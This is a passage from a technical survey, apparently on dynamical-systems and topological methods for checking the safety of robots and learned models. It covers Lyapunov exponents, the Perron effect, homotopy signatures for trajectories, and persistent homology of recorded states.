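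Their theory explains the improvement through shadowing, in which some true trajectory stays close to each of the model's. This happens if the system is uniformly hyperbolic (an idealised kind of chaos) and the model is close to the true system in both value and slope along the model's own trajectories. The model's statistics are then right if the true trajectory is typical. For a map with atypical shadowing trajectories, the networks learned the Jacobian well but still got the exponents wrong.

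Real data rarely include the true Jacobian. *Watch your neighbors* (Ko, Giraldo and Lee, 2026) gets similar information from neighbouring data points. During training, it compares how a small cloud of points spreads or contracts in the data and in the model, leaving out neighbours so close that noise would hide their motion. On the Lorenz system with 10% noise, ordinary training gave a fair velocity field but completely wrong Jacobians. The neighbourhood method gave the most accurate Jacobians on all three test systems and much better Lyapunov exponents. *DySLIM* (2024), which trains a model to match the invariant measure directly, did slightly better on long-run statistics.

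A surrogate can match the positive exponents well and still get the others wrong. For a surrogate of a 40-variable weather model, *Combining data assimilation and machine learning to emulate a dynamical model* (2020) reports that the first twelve exponents were very close to the true ones, while the negative ones were too negative. Forecast errors would grow at the right rate, but the surrogate would recover too quickly from a disturbance that pushed it off the attractor. A model can also match the system's statistics without matching its exponents. A random model that Park and colleagues trained reproduced the Lorenz distribution well, but its negative exponent was −11.8.

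*Certified World Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results without Jacobian training. Its learned models recovered the largest exponent to within 5–12% on three chaotic systems. On the Rössler system, where that exponent is only about 0.07, longer training reduced the error from 44% to 8%. For a fixed time horizon, the error in the exponent is at most proportional to the error in the Jacobian. However, no such bound holds in the limit of infinite time, and the experiments measured prediction errors, not Jacobian errors, so the theory does not guarantee the observed agreement.

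### What can spoil an estimate

The exponent can depend on where the trajectory starts. In the logistic map, a state that starts at exactly 0 stays there, and its exponent is ln 4 instead of ln 2. Valery Oseledets proved that the limits that define the exponents exist for almost every starting point with respect to an ergodic measure (an invariant measure that does not split into separate parts). Kuznetsov and colleagues caution that applying this theorem rigorously is difficult even for the Lorenz system. If a system has several attractors, each can have its own exponents, and a single run samples only one attractor.

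Estimates from finite records can also be unreliable, so a positive estimate is weak evidence of chaos. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that estimates can jump unexpectedly as the computation continues, and that researchers seldom justify when they stop. Krishnamoorthy and Thompson fit a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between two trajectories and obtained 1.38 for a chaotic Lorenz system and 0.7 for a periodic one, whose long-run exponent is zero.

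Noise can lower the estimated Lyapunov exponent. If the distance between two trajectories grows from 0.001 to 1, its logarithm rises by 6.9. If noise makes the initial distance look like 0.1, the measured rise is 2.3, a third of the true value. In Krishnamoorthy and Thompson's tests, 2.5% noise substantially lowered the average estimate, which led them to propose the 0-persistence exponent, a measure based on persistent homology.

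### The Perron effect

Even exact exponents can give the wrong verdict on stability. The Jacobian describes a linearised system, which leaves out all the nonlinear terms. In 1930 the German mathematician Oskar Perron found a system whose linearisation has only negative exponents, although its equilibrium is unstable. Kuznetsov (2008), in *Stability and Oscillations of Dynamical Systems*, gives it as

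ẋ = −ax,
ẏ = (sin ln(t + 1) + cos ln(t + 1) − 2a)y + x²,

with 2a between 1 and about 1.02. For a = 0.505, the linearised system, which lacks the x² term, has exponents −0.505 and −0.01. In the full system, every trajectory that starts with x ≠ 0 has a positive exponent.

The coefficient of y makes y alternately grow and decay over ever longer stretches, with slightly more decay than growth overall, while x² keeps adding tiny amounts to y. An amount added partway through a stretch of decay undergoes only part of that decay but all of the growth that follows. Starting from x = 10⁻⁶ and y = 0, both components are below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ at t = 1,000, so any simulation that stopped there would suggest convergence. But y passes 1 at around t = 1,740 and exceeds 10⁵⁰ by t = 2,575.

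Kuznetsov describes the reverse case, in which the linearisation has a positive exponent but the true trajectories converge. Checking the linearised system's eigenvalues at each moment does not help. In another example, both eigenvalues equal −1 at all times, yet a solution grows like e^t.

Lyapunov had already proved that negative exponents imply asymptotic stability if the linearisation is regular, as all linearisations with constant or periodic coefficients are. The Perron effect therefore cannot occur at an equilibrium of a system whose rule is fixed in time. It can occur when the rule changes over time or the trajectory is irregular. However, for time-varying maps of an interval whose second derivatives share one bound, *Lyapunov exponents, sensitivity, and stability for non-autonomous discrete systems* (2016) proves that a finite negative exponent still implies exponential stability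 if the average defining it converges.

Model error can also change the sign of a Lyapunov exponent. *Small perturbations may change the sign of Lyapunov exponents for linear SDEs* (2022) constructs time-varying random systems whose exponents are all negative, but in which an exponentially decaying error makes one exponent positive.

### Chaos inside a safe region

A positive Lyapunov exponent describes how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, but safety usually depends on where they go, so a positive exponent does not by itself mean that a system is unsafe. For example, the logistic map is chaotic but never leaves the interval from 0 to 1.

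For the Lorenz system, a Lyapunov function can prove the corresponding fact. The equations are ẋ = 10(y − x), ẏ = x(28 − z) − y and ż = xy − (8/3)z. With V = 28x² + 10y² + 10(z − 56)², the derivative is

V̇ = −20[28x² + y² + (8/3)(z − 28)² − 2,091],

with the last number rounded. V falls everywhere outside the ellipsoid on which the bracket is zero, and its highest value on that ellipsoid is about 33,450. Every trajectory therefore ends up in a slightly larger sublevel set and stays there, which keeps |x| below 35. If the system is safe whenever |x| < 40, the proof shows that a trajectory starting inside the set is always safe and that any other trajectory becomes permanently safe after some time, although nobody can predict x far ahead.

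Trained controllers can behave in the same way. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimated the Lyapunov exponents of simulated robots trained with three learning methods. All three methods produced chaotic motion in standing, walking and running tasks, and initial states only 10⁻⁴ apart led to very different trajectories. In the paper's example, the trajectories kept circling within a region of high reward without settling at a point. The exponent can't determine whether that region contains states the robot must avoid, such as a joint angle beyond its limit, so it can't establish whether the robot is safe.

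## Testing whether a trajectory stays in its homotopy class

A Lyapunov function can prove that a robot reaches a door, but not which side of a pillar it passes on the way. Two paths with the same endpoints are in the same homotopy class if one can be continuously deformed into the other while keeping the endpoints fixed and without crossing an obstacle. A program can't test every deformation because there are infinitely many, so it computes a number or a short code for each path and compares those instead.

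### Winding numbers

Put the pillar at the origin, the robot's start at (−3, 0) and the door at (3, 0), so that the robot's left is the upper side. As the robot moves, the line from the pillar to the robot turns. The winding number W is the net angle of this turning, measured in full turns, with counterclockwise turns positive:

W = (1/2π) ∫ (x dy − y dx)/(x² + y²).

A robot that passes on the left has W = −1/2, and one that passes on the right has W = +1/2. A robot that circles the pillar once clockwise and then passes on the left has W = −3/2. Deforming a path with its endpoints fixed can change W only gradually unless the path crosses the pillar. But paths with the same endpoints have values of W that differ by whole numbers, so W stays the same if the path doesn't cross the pillar. With a single pillar the converse also holds, so two paths with the same endpoints and the same W are homotopic.

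A recorded trajectory is a list of positions. To find W, a program adds up the angles between successive positions as seen from the pillar, taking each angle between −180° and 180°. The sum is exact for the path made of straight segments between the samples. If the samples are so sparse that the robot went behind the pillar while the segment between two samples runs in front of it, the result is wrong by a full turn.

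With several obstacles, each path has a list of winding numbers, one per obstacle. Ha and Choi (2015), in *A Topology-Guided Path Integral Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, write this list with complex numbers. They treat the position as a complex number z and choose a point ζₖ inside obstacle k. The k-th entry is

Hₖ = (1/2π) Im ∫ dz/(z − ζₖ).

The integral of 1/(z − ζₖ) is a logarithm, and the imaginary part of a logarithm is an angle, so Hₖ is the winding number about ζₖ. Roboticists call the list of Hₖ values the H-signature. ζₖ can be any point inside the obstacle, whatever its shape, as long as both paths use the same point.

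### The order of the crossings

The H-signature ignores the order in which a path goes around the obstacles. Kolur, Chintalapudi and colleagues (2019), in *Online Motion Planning Over Multiple Homotopy Classes with Gaussian Process Inference*, use a test that records this order. Suppose there are two pillars, A on the left and B on the right, with a vertical ray running upwards from each. A program follows the path and writes a when the path crosses A's ray from left to right, a⁻¹ when it crosses from right to left, and b or b⁻¹ in the same way for B's ray. The program then deletes neighbouring pairs of a letter and its inverse until none are left. Two paths with the same endpoints are homotopic if and only if they end up with the same word.

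A path over both pillars gives ab, and a path under both gives the empty word. If the robot goes over A, changes its mind, backs up over A and then goes under both, the word is aa⁻¹, which cancels. The detour made no difference to the class. (Kolur and colleagues call the word an h-signature, with a small h, which is easy to confuse with the integral above.)

A closed loop that circles A clockwise, then B clockwise, then A counterclockwise, then B counterclockwise has the word aba⁻¹b⁻¹. Its winding number about A is −1 + 1 = 0, and likewise for B, so its H-signature is the same as that of a loop that stays at one point. But no letter is next to its own inverse, so nothing cancels and the loop cannot shrink to a point. A string laid along it would catch on the pillars when pulled tight. Removing B would reduce the word to aa⁻¹ and free the string, and removing A would also free it. The string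 catches only when both pillars are present, so counting turns around each one separately does not detect that the loop is caught.

The same effect occurs with open paths. One robot goes over both pillars to the door, which gives the word ab. Another goes under A, circles B clockwise, returns under A, goes over A and passes under B, which gives the word ba. Both paths have a winding number of −1/2 about each pillar, so they are homologous, but they are not homotopic because their words differ. *Customize Harmonic Potential Fields via Hybrid Optimization over Homotopic Paths* (2025) also illustrates such a pair.

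Homology and homotopy usually give different answers only for absurd routes like the second robot's. If a robot always moves from left to right, it crosses each ray at most once and meets the rays in a fixed order. The winding numbers then determine the word, so homology gives the same answer as homotopy. Most plans for a few seconds of driving towards a goal are of this kind or close to it. The difference matters when a robot doubles back and its earlier path still counts, for example because it drags a cable.

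### Three dimensions and moving obstacles

In three dimensions, a floating ball does not create separate homotopy classes, because a path on one side can be deformed over the ball to the other side. A floor-to-ceiling column does create separate classes, and so does a ring, because a path can go through it or around it. *Entanglement-Free Trajectory Planning for Tethered Mobile Robots with a Slack Tether* (2026) therefore assigns letters only to obstacles that extend all the way through the workspace.

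Bhattacharya, Lipsky and colleagues (2012), in *Invariants for Homology Classes with Application to Optimal Search and Planning Problem*, extend the integral to three and more dimensions. In three dimensions, they replace each obstacle with a closed curve inside it, called a skeleton. To compare two paths, they form a loop by going out along one and back along the other, then compute how many times the loop links with the skeleton. The skeleton of a solid ring must run all the way around the ring, because a small closed curve inside the ring's material would not link with a loop through the hole. A hollow ring needs two curves. The method uses homology because homotopy calculations take too much computation in high dimensions.

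A moving obstacle on a flat floor also makes the problem three-dimensional, with time as the third coordinate. A pedestrian's path is then a curve through space and time. *SHINE* extends this curve beyond the planned period, closes it into a loop, and treats it as a wire carrying one unit of current. By Ampère's law, the magnetic field added up along a closed path equals the current through it, in suitable units. For the loop formed by two candidate trajectories, the sum is 0 if the pedestrian's wire does not pass between them and 1 or −1 if it does.

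Timing alone can change the class. Suppose the robot drives from (−3, 0) to (3, 0) at 1 m/s, reaching the origin after 3 seconds, while a pedestrian walks up the y-axis at the same speed. If the pedestrian reaches the origin after 2 seconds, the line from the robot to the pedestrian turns 161° counterclockwise during the robot's 6-second drive. If the pedestrian arrives after 4 seconds, the line turns 161° clockwise. On a map without time, both cases look like the same collision because the paths cross. *TRUST-Planner* (2025) therefore defines homotopy in space and time, so that a drone may cross an obstacle's track as long as the obstacle is elsewhere at that moment.

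The line between any two moving agents turns as they pass each other, and the amount it turns gives a winding number. In *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (2025), the sign of this number encodes the side on which the agents pass, and its size shows how far they have got in passing. A learned planner chooses a target winding number for each encounter, and a conventional controller steers the agent to achieve it.

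With m agents there are m(m − 1)/2 pairwise winding numbers, and all of them can match even when the trajectories belong to different homotopy classes. The agents' trajectories form a braid, with one strand per agent. *Future-Interactions-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Braid Theory* (2026) uses the crossings of the strands to record which car yields and which overtakes. *Distributed Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems under Topological Constraints* (2026) points out that different braids can have identical winding numbers. For example, if the pillars A and B in the two-pillar loop are replaced by people standing still and a third person walks the loop around them, every pairwise winding number ends at zero, but the strands are tangled.

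### Spaces where no test can exist

The word test works on a floor with pillars because only inverse pairs cancel. Other spaces have additional rules for reducing words. The word problem is to decide whether a given word reduces to the empty word under a given set of rules. Pyotr Novikov and William Boone proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can solve it for some finite sets of rules. Every finite set of rules describes the loops in some region of five-dimensional space. Therefore, no algorithm can decide in every space whether two paths are homotopic, whereas linear algebra can decide whether they are homologous in any space built from finitely many pieces.

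This limit has little practical effect. A robot arm with five joints moves in a five-dimensional space of joint angles, but ordinary obstacles are unlikely to produce an undecidable case. Bhattacharya and Ghrist (2017), in *Path Homotopy Invariants and their Application to Optimal Trajectory Planning*, give algorithms for several kinds of space harder than a floor with pillars, including the space around knotted and linked obstacles. A more common reason to use homology is that it takes less computation.

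### The clearance rule

Often we know one good path and want to show that a nearby trajectory belongs to the same class. We do not need a signature if the trajectory stays close enough to that path.

Let γ(s) be the reference path and x(s) the trajectory, with s running from 0 to 1 and the same endpoints. Let d(s) be the distance from γ(s) to the nearest obstacle, and suppose that ‖x(s) − γ(s)‖ < d(s) for every s. Deform the reference path into the trajectory along straight lines:

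h(s, a) = (1 − a)γ(s) + a x(s), with a running from 0 to 1.

The distance from h(s, a) to γ(s) is a‖x(s) − γ(s)‖, which is less than d(s). Every obstacle is at least d(s) away from γ(s), so h(s, a) is never inside one. The deformation is also continuous, and it keeps the endpoints fixed because x and γ agree there, so the two paths are homotopic. Setting a = 1 shows that the trajectory itself avoids every obstacle.

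The proof works in any number of dimensions. It also works for moving obstacles if s is time and d(s) is the clearance at that time. If the robot is not treated as a point, d(s) must be the clearance minus the robot's radius.

The rule compares points with the same s, so staying near the path as a whole is not enough. Suppose the reference path circles a pillar once at a distance of 1 m, and the trajectory follows the same circle twice. Every point of the trajectory lies on the reference path, but the two are in different homotopy classes. At some s, the trajectory is on the opposite side of the pillar from the matching reference point, so the rule's condition fails, as it should.

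De Groot and colleagues describe a related test, universal visibility deformation, which draws straight lines between two trajectories at several matching times and checks that no line hits an obstacle. The clearance rule guarantees that these lines are clear at every time, but checking only several times could miss a thin obstacle between the lines.

Real trajectories seldom end exactly where the reference path does. The straight-line deformation still avoids the obstacles, but it moves the endpoints, so the definition of homotopy no longer applies directly. We can fix this by adding a short straight link from γ(0) to x(0) and another from x(1) to γ(1). The rule shows that the links avoid the obstacles, and the extended trajectory is homotopic to the reference path. This treats the links as harmless, which is reasonable if both endpoints are inside the same doorway.

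Cao and colleagues let a path's endpoints move only within a set of allowed starts and a set of allowed goals. Without this restriction, any path could shrink to its starting point, so all paths on a connected floor would belong to the same class.

### Using a Lyapunov bound

The clearance rule requires a bound on the tracking error e = x − γ, which a Lyapunov function can supply. For example, let V = eᵀPe with P = diag(1, 4), so that V = e₁² + 4e₂². If V provably never exceeds 0.04 m², then the error never exceeds √0.04 = 0.2 m, because e₁² + e₂² ≤ V.

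If the reference path stays at least 0.3 m from every obstacle, then by the clearance rule every trajectory that meets the bound passes each obstacle on the same side as the reference path and is in the same homotopy class. A signature computed from a recorded run gives the class of that run only.

A clearance of 0.15 m does not by itself guarantee that the trajectory stays in its homotopy class, because the robot may be 0.2 m off its path and could hit the obstacle or pass it on the wrong side. It may still be enough, depending on the direction of the obstacle. The condition V ≤ 0.04 describes an ellipse around the reference point that extends 0.2 m in the first direction but only 0.1 m in the second. A wall parallel to the first direction and 0.15 m away in the second lies outside this ellipse. The straight lines of the deformation stay inside the ellipse, so if that wall is the only obstacle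 nearby, the trajectory stays in its class.

Convergence can also reduce the clearance the path needs. If V̇ ≤ −2V, the error is at most 0.2e^(−t) m and falls below 0.15 m after 0.29 seconds, so a clearance of 0.15 m is enough on any part of the path the robot reaches after that.

This test requires a bound on V that holds for the real robot. If an unmodelled disturbance lets V rise to 0.1, the error can reach 0.32 m, so even a clearance of 0.3 m is too small. For most robots, e also includes velocity errors, so the test must compare the clearance with the largest position error that V allows.

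### Choosing a route through a crowd

*SHINE* is a planner that learns from recorded pedestrians which way to go around people. It generates several candidate trajectories from different homology classes. For each candidate and each nearby person, it records a 0 if the candidate passes the person on the same side as a straight line to the goal would, and a 1 otherwise. A neural network takes a candidate's digits and the last 2.8 seconds of everyone's motion, and estimates how far those digits are from those of the route a human would choose. The robot picks the candidate with the lowest estimate, and an optimiser turns it into a smooth motion.

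The researchers trained the network on four of five recorded scenes, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each scene. When people had a choice of classes, the network predicted the class they took 95.1% of the time on average. Always choosing the shortest candidate was right 77.2% of the time. People rarely change their minds once they have begun to pass someone, which makes the task easier for every method. Accuracy fell to 74.9% when the digits recorded whether the path passed each person on the left or right, instead of comparing it with the straight line, although the information was the same. Doubling the prediction period to 9.6 seconds without retraining reduced accuracy to 88.1%.

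Choosing a humanlike class did not make the robot safer in simulation. In 50 runs along a corridor with 12 pedestrians, *SHINE* and an optimiser without any topological component both succeeded 98% of the time, though *SHINE* moved more smoothly. In a laboratory with five people, *SHINE* passed behind a crossing pedestrian 67% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier topological planner that favoured fast routes.

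A planner that selects a class must also make sure the robot stays in it. De Groot and colleagues found that an optimiser started in one class can produce a trajectory in another, so they added constraints that keep the trajectory on the chosen side of each obstacle. *SHINE*'s optimiser only penalises straying from the selected route, so it would make sense to recompute the signature after optimisation.

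### Retraining a policy to take the other side

The first section mentioned a policy that swerves right when a new task requires swerving left. Cao and colleagues prove that if the policy and the environment are continuous, changing the policy's parameters continuously deforms its trajectories continuously. Some trajectory between the right swerve and the left one must therefore hit the barrier. Collisions carry a large penalty, so training in small steps pushes the parameters back to where they started.

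Cao and colleagues count any set of heavily penalised states as a barrier, even if no physical object is involved, such as the angles at which a feeding robot's spoon would miss the patient's mouth. Their remedy is to remove the penalty, train the policy on the new task, and then restore the penalty in stages. The table gives the average number of training steps in thousands. "Over" means that more than half the runs reached the limit without success.

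| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Training from scratch | Removing and restoring the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, smallest barrier | 141 | 55 | 117 |
| Navigation, largest barrier | 241 | 77 | 112 |
| Lunar lander, left to right | over 300 | 232 | 75 |
| Robot arm reaching around a wall, left to right | over 500 | over 500 | 309 |
| Four-legged walker, leg down to leg up | 2,059 | 2,290 | 1,420 |
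| Feeding, spoon up to spoon down | over 2,000 | 494 | 416 |

Fine-tuning usually did badly, as the theory predicts, and on the simple navigation tasks discarding the old policy would have been better. But a difference in class is not always a serious obstacle. Fine-tuning the walker succeeded slightly faster than training it from scratch, and the reverse task, from leg up to leg down, was easy for all the methods. Homotopy is symmetric, so it cannot explain why one direction was harder. The theorem also assumes small steps, and a large enough step can jump across the barrier. The remedy requires knowing the barrier in advance and, in most cases, having a simulator where the penalty can be switched off.

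### Learned planners that lose a route

If half the demonstrators pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise its average error may learn the path in between, which goes through the pillar. *MIMIC-D* (2025) reports that a simple imitation network failed this way, cutting through a central obstacle in nearly every run. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a trajectory step by step, can produce both routes instead of their average, and they reproduced the demonstrations well in *MIMIC-D*'s experiments.

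Learned policies don't always keep both routes. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), a robot rotates a T-shaped block to a target angle and can push it clockwise or counterclockwise. Both directions were equally common in every training batch, but the policy from each of the ten training runs used one direction almost exclusively. The preferred direction varied between runs, so the geometry of the task was not the cause. Each trajectory may look good on its own, so we can detect the loss of a route only by counting the homotopy classes over many runs.

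*Topological Motion Planning Diffusion* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to propose routes for a robot that drags a cable. The model generates dozens of candidates, with extra noise for variety, and a second program keeps one from each homotopy class. The second program appends each candidate to the robot's whole previous path, pulls the imaginary cable tight, and accepts the candidate if the cable's winding number about every obstacle is between −0.95 and 0.95, where 1 would be a complete wrap.

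In 100 simulated trials among dense obstacles, this method avoided tangles 97% of the time. The rate was 40% for the same kind of diffusion planner without the filter, and 93% and 86% for two conventional planners with winding-number checks. In a separate test, a moderate amount of extra noise worked best, with a rate of 95%, compared with 89% for less noise and 83% for more.

The 97% is not a guarantee, partly because the program returns its top-ranked candidate even when none passes the filter. The definition of a tangle is also incomplete. A cable laid along the loop aba⁻¹b⁻¹ has winding number zero about both pillars, so it would pass the filter and count as a success in the results, which use the same criterion, even though the robot could not reel it in. Checking the word as well as the winding numbers would catch this case.

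### Predicting who goes first

Self-driving cars need to predict whether another car will yield. When two cars approach a crossing, the direction in which the line between them turns depends on which car goes first. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues, 2025) used this direction to test prediction models on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city traffic. It compared only the direction of turning because the predicted endpoints differ from the real ones.

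They looked for pairs of cars whose paths start apart and later meet, where the cars reach the meeting point less than six seconds apart. Only 351 of 16,756 pairs qualified, 41 of them in the test set. For each moment, they simulated one car speeding up and the other slowing down, and vice versa, to see which crossing orders were still possible without a collision. They then checked whether the model predicted those orders.

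AgentFormer is a neural network that makes five joint predictions for all the cars. Its most likely prediction had the right order 74.0% of the time, while assuming that every car keeps its speed and heading gave the right order 80.6% of the time. At least one of the five predictions had the right order 89.3% of the time, but 69.8% of the time the five left out an order that was still possible. Some omissions are unavoidable with only a few predictions for a busy scene, and even an idealised model that was given the cars' routes left out a possible order 18.6% of the time.

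At the last moment when both orders were possible, AgentFormer's most likely prediction had the wrong order for four of the 41 pairs, and all five predictions were wrong for two of them. These counts are small, and the simulations allowed only comfortable acceleration and braking. Still, the distance between predicted and actual positions, the usual measure of accuracy, can be almost the same whether the predicted order is right or wrong.

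### What the class leaves out

A homotopy class does not depend on speed or force. A robot that creeps past a pillar is in the same class as one that races past on the same side, a millimetre away. An arm can set down a cup gently or crush it while following the same path. Including time in the description distinguishes robots that pass before a pedestrian from those that pass after, but not how far apart in time they pass. A robot that crosses a tenth of a second behind someone is in the same class as one that waits five seconds.

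The class also depends on the map. If the map doesn't include a box someone left on the floor, the signature has no entry for the box, so paths to its left, to its right and straight through it all have the same signature. The clearance rule also misses the box, because it measures distance only to known obstacles.

When obstacles move, the planner's map depends on a prediction of where they will go. De Groot and colleagues tested their planner in a simulated corridor with 12 pedestrians. When the planner assumed that everyone would keep walking at a constant velocity, the robot collided in 7% of the runs. When it used the same model of pedestrian behaviour that drove the simulation, the robot collided in 2%. Most of the collisions therefore came from wrong predictions of where people would walk.

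## Persistent homology of recorded trajectories

We can compute winding numbers and words only if we know where the obstacles are. Often we have only a record of states that the system visited or could safely occupy. We can use persistent homology to look for holes in this record and list them in a barcode. Small errors in the points change the barcode only slightly. But the barcode doesn't depend on the order in which the system visited the points, so we can't use it to distinguish motion towards an equilibrium from motion away from it.

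### A barcode by hand

Six points, numbered 1 to 6, are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring points are 1 apart, points two steps apart are √3 (about 1.73) apart, and opposite points are 2 apart. For a chosen distance d, we join every pair of points that are at most d apart. Wherever three points are all joined to one another, we fill in the triangle, and we do the same for tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The points, edges, triangles and higher-dimensional pieces are called simplices, and together they form a simplicial complex called the Vietoris–Rips complex. As d grows, the complex gains simplices and never loses any. This growing sequence of complexes is called a filtration.

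Below d = 1 there are six separate pieces. At d = 1 the edges between neighbours appear. Five of these edges merge the six pieces into one, and the sixth closes a loop. The loop stays open until d = 1.73, when triangles cover it. The barcode therefore has six bars for connected pieces, all starting at 0, of which five end at 1 and one never ends. It also has one bar for the loop, from 1 to 1.73.

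The barcode has one more bar, which misleadingly indicates an enclosed hollow from d = 1.73 to d = 2, although all six points lie in a plane. The complex fills in a triangle whenever its three sides are short enough, and the eight triangles present at d = 1.73 fit together like the surface of an octahedron. Growing a disc around each point and tracking the holes in the combined area avoids the problem, since a flat area cannot enclose a hollow.

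### Matrix reduction

A program finds the bars with a procedure much like Gaussian elimination. It lists the simplices in order of appearance, placing each one after its faces, and builds a matrix with one row and one column for each simplex. An edge's column has a 1 in the rows of its two endpoints, and a triangle's column has a 1 in the rows of its three edges. Arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. The program processes the columns from left to right. If a column's lowest 1 is in the same row as the lowest 1 of an earlier column, the program adds the earlier column to the later one. It repeats this until the later column is zero or its lowest 1 is in a new row.

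In the hexagon, the edges 12, 23, 34, 45, 56 and 16 appear first. The column of each of the first five has its lowest 1 in a new row, so each of these edges merges two pieces. The column of edge 16 marks points 1 and 6. Adding the column of 56 leaves 1 and 5, adding that of 45 leaves 1 and 4, and so on until the column is zero, which means that edge 16 closed a loop.

At d = 1.73 the edges 13, 35 and 15 appear, followed by the triangles 123, 345, 156 and 135. The other simplices of this size can come later. The columns of the first three triangles are already reduced. Reducing the column of triangle 135 requires adding the other three to it, which leaves the edges of a loop, 12, 23, 34, 45, 56 and 16. The lowest 1 in the reduced column is in the row of edge 16, so triangle 135 ends the loop that edge 16 closed.

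In the worst case, the time needed to compute persistent homology by matrix reduction grows as the cube of the number of simplices, and a Vietoris–Rips complex on 1,000 points can have 166 million triangles. *Topological Trajectory Classification with Filtrations of Simplicial Complexes and Persistent Homology* (Pokorny, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2016) uses a much smaller complex. The simplices of this complex come from a Delaunay triangulation, which divides the space between points into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and the complex has the same holes as the union of balls of radius r around the points. For a million points in the plane, a laptop took about five seconds in all. For 100,000 points in four dimensions, the triangulation took 251 seconds and the matrix reduction only 0.46 seconds. For n points in d dimensions, the number of simplices in the triangulation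 can grow as n^⌈d/2⌉, so the approach becomes impractical as d grows.

### Small errors and stray points

The stability theorem limits how much the barcode can change when the points do. Perea and Harer (2013), in *Sliding Windows and Persistence*, state it for two sets of points X and Y as

d_B(X, Y) ≤ 2 d_H(X, Y).

Here d_H is the Hausdorff distance, the smallest ε for which every point of each set is within ε of some point of the other. The bottleneck distance d_B between two barcodes is the largest shift of any endpoint under the best pairing of their bars, where an unpaired bar counts as a shift of half its length. If no point moves by more than ε, the endpoints of long bars therefore move by at most 2ε, and only bars of length 4ε or less can appear or disappear. The hexagon's loop has a bar of length 0.73, so it cannot disappear if every position error is below 0.18.

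The theorem gives little protection against outliers, because d_H is a worst-case distance. A seventh point at the centre of the hexagon is exactly 1 from all the others, so at d = 1 it forms six triangles that cover the loop as soon as it closes, and the loop's bar vanishes. This is consistent with the theorem, since the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is 1 and the endpoints may move by up to 2. Sampling the circle densely would restore the bar, but it would still end at 1 instead of 1.73.

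A stray point far outside the circle does less harm. At a distance of 10 from the centre, in line with one of the six points, it adds a bar of length 9 for a separate piece but leaves the loop's bar unchanged. The theorem alone does not guarantee this, because it allows the endpoints to move by up to 18.

The theorem also does not cover the choice of units. A robot's state usually combines angles, positions and speeds, and multiplying one of these by ten can create or destroy a long bar. Merkt, Ivan and colleagues (2020), in *Memory Clustering using Persistent Homology for Multimodality- and Discontinuity-Sensitive Learning*, set the relative scales by hand.

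### How many samples are enough

A stable barcode may still be wrong, because the points may be too sparse to show the real holes. In 2008 Partha Niyogi, Stephen Smale and Shmuel Weinberger proved that sufficiently dense samples recover the holes of a smooth, closed shape, such as a circle or sphere. The density required depends on the shape's reach τ, the largest number for which every point closer than τ to the shape has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius. If the samples lie on the shape, every point of the shape is within ε/2 of a sample, and ε < √(3/5) τ, or about 0.77τ, then the union of balls of radius ε around the samples has the same holes as the shape.

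A circle needs at least nine evenly spaced points to meet the condition. The hexagon's six points were enough to detect the loop, so the condition is stricter than necessary. The required density depends on the shape's finest detail. If a robot's limit cycle is a metre across but passes within 2 cm of itself, its reach is at most 1 cm, and the condition requires a sample within about 4 mm of every point on the cycle.

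The data alone cannot establish the reach, because two strands of the cycle might run closer together than the samples show. Data alone also could not establish the Lipschitz constant that Zhou and colleagues needed to transfer a stability proof.

### Periodic motion from one sensor

A single sensor produces a list of numbers. These lie on a line, where there can be no loops, even if the robot's motion is perfectly periodic. The remedy is to treat several successive readings as one point. For a signal f, Perea and Harer define the sliding-window point

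SW(t) = (f(t), f(t + τ), …, f(t + Mτ)),

where τ is now the delay between readings. Moving t along the recording gives a cloud of points in M + 1 dimensions.

For f(t) = cos t and M = 1, the points are (cos t, cos(t + τ)). They trace a circle when the delay is a quarter period. A half-period delay gives (cos t, −cos t), a straight segment with no loop. A very short delay, such as τ = 0.1, gives an ellipse with semi-axes of about 1.41 and 0.07, so a little noise would fill the hole. Perea and Harer prove that for any M the windows of a cosine trace an ellipse. If M is at least 2, the ellipse becomes a circle when the window covers M/(M + 1) of a period, so for large M the window should span almost a full period.

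If no reading is off by more than e, each window point moves by at most e√(M + 1). The best circle has radius √((M + 1)/2), so its loop bar is about 1.22√(M + 1) long if the samples are dense. By the stability theorem, the bar is certain to survive if e is below about 0.3, or 30% of the signal's amplitude, for any M.

Windows also help when a path crosses itself. *Topological data analysis of C. elegans locomotion and behavior* (2021) uses them to separate the crossing strands of a curve, after which persistent homology finds a single loop. *Sliding Window Persistence of Quasiperiodic Functions* (Perea, 2021) extends the approach to signals that never repeat exactly because they combine frequencies whose ratio is irrational, such as cos t + cos(√2 t). With a suitable window, their points fill a torus, which has two independent loops and a hollow.

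A loop does not prove that a series is periodic. *Cyclicality, Periodicity and the Topology of Time Series* (2019) gives an example of a nonperiodic series whose windows form clear loops. It also leaves the choice of window dimension to the researcher. Even a loop that comes from a limit cycle does not show that the cycle is stable, because a system started exactly on an unstable cycle also traces a loop.

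The theory also doesn't settle how long a bar must be to count. Biologists faced this question when they used the method to find genes with cyclic activity, as in *SW1PerS* (Perea, Deckard and colleagues, 2015). *TimeCycle*, a later tool, shuffles the changes between successive measurements to build many new series, and repeats the calculation on each. If few of the shuffled series have as strong a loop as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation. The same test would work for a robot's sensor readings.

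### Sorting routes without a map

Pokorny and colleagues use persistent homology to classify paths by their route around obstacles, without needing a description of the obstacles. Their input is a set of collision-free states, which a program can collect by sampling states at random and discarding those in collision. They build the filtration on these samples and approximate each path by a chain of edges. To compare two paths with the same endpoints, they combine the two chains and delete every edge that occurs in both, which leaves one or more closed loops. If triangles present at scale r fill these loops, the paths belong to the same class at that scale.

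One test of the method used a simulated arm with four joints that had to pass through a narrow gap. The barcode of 100,000 collision-free poses had one long loop bar. Once the matrix was reduced, sorting 1,000 paths took about half a second. For r between 0.301 and 0.382, the paths fell into exactly two classes. The arm's second link pointed left as it went through the gap in one class and right in the other. This distinction was not part of the program's input, and it would be hard to spot in a list of joint angles.

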